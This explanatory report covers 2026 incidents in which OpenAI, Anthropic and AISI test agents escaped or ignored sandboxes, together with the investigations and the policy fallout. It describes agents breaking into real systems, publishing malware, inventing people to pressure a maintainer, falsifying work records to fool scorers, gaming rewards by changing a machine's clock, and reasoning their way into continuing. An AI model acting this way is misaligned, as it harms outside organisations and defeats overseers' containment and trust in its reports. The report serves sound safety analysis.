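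Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. The investigators found successful attempts in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had. All were small tests that were easy to spot. In the cases the investigators examined, the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. These attempts illustrate the need for logs that a confined system cannot alter, which Babcock and colleagues had asked for.

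### Six days at OpenAI

METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company limited their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how well the company's safeguards worked. They couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

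OpenAI could remove non-public information from the METR report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the text notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It also acknowledges considering during editing whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

Because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made mistakes that they sometimes noticed only much later, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from stored files, but the finding about motives is less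 reliable because it depends on which passages GPT-5.6 Sol selected and on what agents wrote about their own reasons.

### A test left online by mistake, and one put online on purpose

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left the environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

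Anthropic has since published a longer assessment. In one incident, which spanned four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public library that most Python programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

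In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of runs that the first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic has also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. It usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were given the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to identify the system as real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards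 conclusions that allowed it to continue, and admits that in July it relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of case, in which all the agents had deliberately been given internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

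The most serious incident involved an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of actual harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only an alert person prevented it. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, though other agents misbehaved even with proper instructions.

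Only OpenAI's agents defeated a working barrier. AISI stresses that no agent broke out of a sandbox in its incidents, and in Anthropic's incidents there was no barrier between Claude and the internet.

### Why there is no general escape rate

Dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs gives results too far apart to be estimates of the same quantity.

| Where the figure comes from | Runs or agents that acted outside the test | Total |
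|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Tens of thousands of agents |
| Anthropic, first search | 6 runs | 141,006 runs |
| Anthropic, wider search | 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| AISI | 10 runs | 122 runs |

BTW Media explains that the 141,006 runs Anthropic searched did not all give Claude an equal chance to escape. The runs used different models, tests and settings, and many may have given Claude no reason or opportunity to act outside the test environment. The number of incidents found also depends on how thorough the search was, and Anthropic's search missed one.

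The runs were also not independent. OpenAI's agents recruited one another, one of AISI's agents left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and four of Anthropic's seven runs attacked the same company.

Mythos 5's behavior varied greatly with the setting. It accounts for one run in Anthropic's first search. At AISI it acted outside the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic then built a simulated version of the software-library incident, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted limits, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time. In all three situations, the model was asked to hack something and its usual safeguards were removed, so these figures don't predict how it would behave in ordinary tasks, such as helping someone with a spreadsheet.

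### Poor engineering, or agents that will keep trying?

Many security engineers see the incidents as ordinary failures of isolation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that OpenAI's environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading packages. Khlaaf used to audit systems for nuclear power plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. On this view, the agents' motives matter little, because a well-built environment would have contained them whatever they were trying to do.

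Anthropic's incidents support the argument most strongly. The company believes they would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. OpenAI's case also supports the argument, because staff had seen the route out and left the same kind of service in place.

But good isolation takes more than buying a standard product. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which tested whether GPT-5.6-Cyber could break out of an ordinary virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one). The model succeeded so often that the tester concluded that no off-the-shelf virtual machine would contain a modern agent with hacking skills. The result doesn't show that a purpose-built container would also fail.

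Ajeya Cotra calls hardening alone a "losing battle" as long as agents keep the same motives and gain skill. She assumes that training will keep producing agents that look for forbidden ways to finish a task, and that these agents will become able to find openings faster than engineers can close them.

OpenAI's review of its own training supports the first premise. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Fixing the sandbox without fixing the rewards would leave the next model with the same tendency. Similarly, removing o1-preview's ability to rewrite a chess position would have solved only half of that problem.

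This behavior can change, however. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. OpenAI found that ExploitGym agents could become more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers' agents use. Both results are preliminary. The newer Claude models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet.

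The second premise is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents got out again less than two days after it repaired the package service on 6 July, which suggests that defenders cannot keep up. But the repair was hurried, so it was a poor test of what careful engineers could do. Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws before agents find them, as OpenAI has started to do. An OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody could patch everything a creative AI might try. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network wants stronger containment, but also preparation for a time when the best available methods fail.

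An experiment could help settle this. Engineers would build the most secure environment they could, give agents a strong reason to leave it, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. Khlaaf's side would have a much better case if several generations failed to get out, while Cotra's side would if each generation found a new way out despite competent repairs. The engineers would need to run the test where an escape could do little damage.

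Alan Woodward, a computer security specialist, denies that OpenAI's system went rogue. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, says that using the word for software unhelpfully treats it as human. The known facts support them if going rogue means that a system adopts its own goal and turns against its makers. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no goals in its transcripts beyond the assigned exercise.

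The agents had instructions from ExploitGym to use only the specified flaw, and many of them recognised that attacking Hugging Face was wrong. Like Bostrom's paperclip agent, they could do serious damage without a hidden goal.

METR spent six days at OpenAI but did not cover whether agents would go further if a task required it, or which training caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR listed both questions for future investigations, along with whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Anthropic's experiments provide part of an answer for its own models, since Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue its attack when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it.

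The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, points out that agents were still getting out in September, when OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had contacted an outside chatbot. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes changed one another's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared store. If email or shared documents replaced that store, harmful instructions could spread among people's personal agents like a computer worm.

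Green's comparison suggests a limit to the engineering argument. A laboratory can isolate a test environment completely, with some inconvenience. But a personal assistant is not much use if it cannot read its owner's email, so people will keep giving it that access and will have to rely partly on how it responds to what it reads. Sandboxing could therefore be enough for tests but still fail to protect people who use agents every day.

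### What changed afterwards

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment and stopped all use of the model mainly responsible, including further training. High-risk agents must now run inside virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. The company says it designed the new system assuming that any single layer may fail, which is the principle of layered containment. It is also extending automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning to all training and testing of its most advanced models. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

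Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, describes the company's own measures, which include closer monitoring and requirements for outside partners to meet before testing unreleased models without safeguards. METR has agreed to investigate the four Claude incidents for at least eight weeks, with much wider access than it had at OpenAI. AISI no longer grants internet access by default and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

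Companies made these disclosures largely by choice. Booth writes that laws in California and New York require them to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But according to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

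Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers doubted the Commission had the power to act, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and the agents were still in testing when they got out.
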